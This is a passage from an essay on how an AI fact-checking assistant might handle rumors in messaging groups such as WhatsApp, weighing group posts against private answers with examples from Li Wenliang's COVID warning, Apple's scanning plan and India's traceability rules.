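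A correction posted in the group reaches far more people than a private answer, but so does a mistake. Suppose 1,000 groups of 50 people all receive a kidnapping warning, and the assistant is wrong 5% of the time. If one member of each group asks privately, 950 people get a right answer and 50 get a wrong one. If the assistant posts in every group, 47,500 people see a right answer and 2,500 see a wrong one. After a wrong private answer, the other 49 members of the group can still disagree with the person who asked, whereas a wrong post reaches all 50 at once. If the assistant wrongly posts that the warning is confirmed, the few who would have urged the others to wait may now join them.

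This suggests that an assistant posting unasked may say where an old photograph came from. It should never endorse an accusation or repeat a name, and it shouldn't call an event false only because a similar one was false last year.

A bot that reads a group's messages may also discourage people from speaking openly. Chou and colleagues surveyed 374 users of messaging apps, mostly WhatsApp and only one on LINE. Just 14.5% would let a bot in a group read every message, while 31.1% would limit it to messages that mention it. After learning what bots can read, 68.4% said they would avoid sensitive or controversial topics in a group that had one (this figure excludes Discord users because the survey had described that app's rules incorrectly). These are stated intentions, and people often put up with more than they say they will. But a frightened member could easily start a second group without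 the bot, and the rumor would then spread among people who had chosen to avoid its corrections.

According to BOOM's *How to be a fact checking warrior on WhatsApp*, Banaji and colleagues suggested a "beacon" that would let users flag messages that may lead to violence. This would be less intrusive because a person in the chat would decide what to share, so no software would have to read the rest. Its weakness is that it again depends on someone in the group being worried enough to act.

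### When the rumor is true

On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told a WeChat group of former medical-school classmates that seven people linked to a local seafood market had SARS. He asked his classmates to warn their families. Screenshots soon spread outside the group. On 3 January 2020, police made him sign a reprimand for false statements that had "seriously disturbed social order". The disease turned out to be COVID-19, and Li died of it on 7 February. In March, after an official inquiry, the police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family.

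An assistant posting corrections in that group would have had plausible grounds for correcting Li's message. On 31 December, the city's health commission said it had found no clear evidence that the disease spread between people. Li had also got the name slightly wrong, because the virus was a new relative of the one that causes SARS. An assistant checking the whole message could have rated it "false", although the part that mattered to his classmates' families was true.

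Fingerprint matching would have helped the authorities too. Li's warning spread as screenshots, and one new entry on the list could have labelled or blocked every copy. Nobody can tell from a 256-bit fingerprint whether it represents a hoax or evidence of a cover-up. The police managed without such a tool because WeChat isn't end-to-end encrypted and the screenshots showed Li's name. WhatsApp's encryption currently obstructs this kind of policing, but a list on every phone would give a government a reason to demand additions to it.

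Apple met this objection in 2021, when it announced that iPhones would compare photographs being uploaded to its online storage with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Critics warned that governments would ask Apple to search for other pictures too, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. A list of debunked rumors is easier to guard against misuse because it can be public. Each entry could link to the picture and the fact-check, and could require approval from fact-checkers in more than one country. The phone should show a label and let the user decide whether to send the picture, so that a wrongful entry can't block a message.

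The data the phone reports also matters. Reis and colleagues mention that WhatsApp's owner could count matches and collect statistics on users who repeatedly send listed content. That option would turn the warning system into a way of identifying people, which the Indian government has wanted from WhatsApp since the killings of 2018.

That year, the IT ministry pressed the company to make messages traceable, and WhatsApp refused. In February 2021, India issued rules that require large messaging services to identify the "first originator" of a message when a court or an authorised official orders it. The order must concern serious offences, such as those involving state security, public order or sexual abuse, and must be a last resort. The service doesn't have to reveal the contents of any other message. If a message came from abroad, the first person to send it in India counts as its originator.

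WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court that May. It argued that it can't know in advance which message the authorities will ask about, so it would have to keep a fingerprint of every message. The government replied that privacy has limits and that the rule covers only serious crimes. Its position has some merit, because whoever cut the ending off the Karachi film helped start a panic in which people died, and encryption makes that person very hard to find.

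But tracing works only after the harm, and it may lead to the wrong person. The first Indian sender of the Karachi clip could have been a parent who believed it, and anyone who retypes a rumor becomes the first sender of a new message. The rule would have worked far better against Li, who wrote his warning himself and whose offence, as the police described it, was against public order. A doctor who knows that the state can find the first sender has a strong reason to say nothing, even to his classmates.

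### An answer for one person or for the group

A private answer avoids most of these problems, but someone then has to decide whether to share it with the group, and whoever does may face a bad reaction. *Community‐Driven Fact‐Checking on WhatsApp* found that people corrected in a group often ignored the correction, and that some took offence. Administrators made at most about 20% of the corrections, so ordinary members with no authority over the chat made most of them. Chadwick, in *New Study*, reports that misinformation is emotionally harder to challenge in small groups of relatives and friends, because members trust one another and feel less need to check.

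Peer corrections can reduce belief in a rumor, as the experiments in India showed, but no one in those experiments risked angering a relative. In a village where parents are already keeping their children home, if a member of the chat defends two strangers, others may ask why he is on the strangers' side.

The assistant should therefore answer privately first and then offer a choice. The user could write to the person who sent the warning, who can delete it for everyone without losing face. Many people will have read it by then, but those who open the chat later won't. An administrator can also delete it, unless, as in North Musi Rawas, the warnings come from the head of the village. Or the user could let the assistant post a short note in the group under its own name:

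> The photo in the message about a white van comes from a 2024 car advertisement in Brazil (link). It doesn't show anyone in Nashik. I don't know whether a child is missing. If you know of a missing child, you can report it by calling 112.

Letting users anonymously ask the assistant to post a note in the chat would keep the best feature of Auntie Meiyu, that no relative has to do the contradicting. The assistant would need to read only the message the user shared. WhatsApp doesn't currently offer this, since a tagged question to Meta AI shows who asked. The feature would have to respect the setting that keeps AI out of a chat, and allow only one note per rumor so that nobody could use it to pester the group. Everyone in a family of six would guess who had asked, but people in a group of 200 probably wouldn't, and someone there who knows the child could then reply to settle what the assistant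 can't.

If the messages have changed to "we have caught them", the assistant should stop suggesting notes and corrections for the group. A member who argues with the crowd under their own name could become its next target, so they should call the police from somewhere safe instead.
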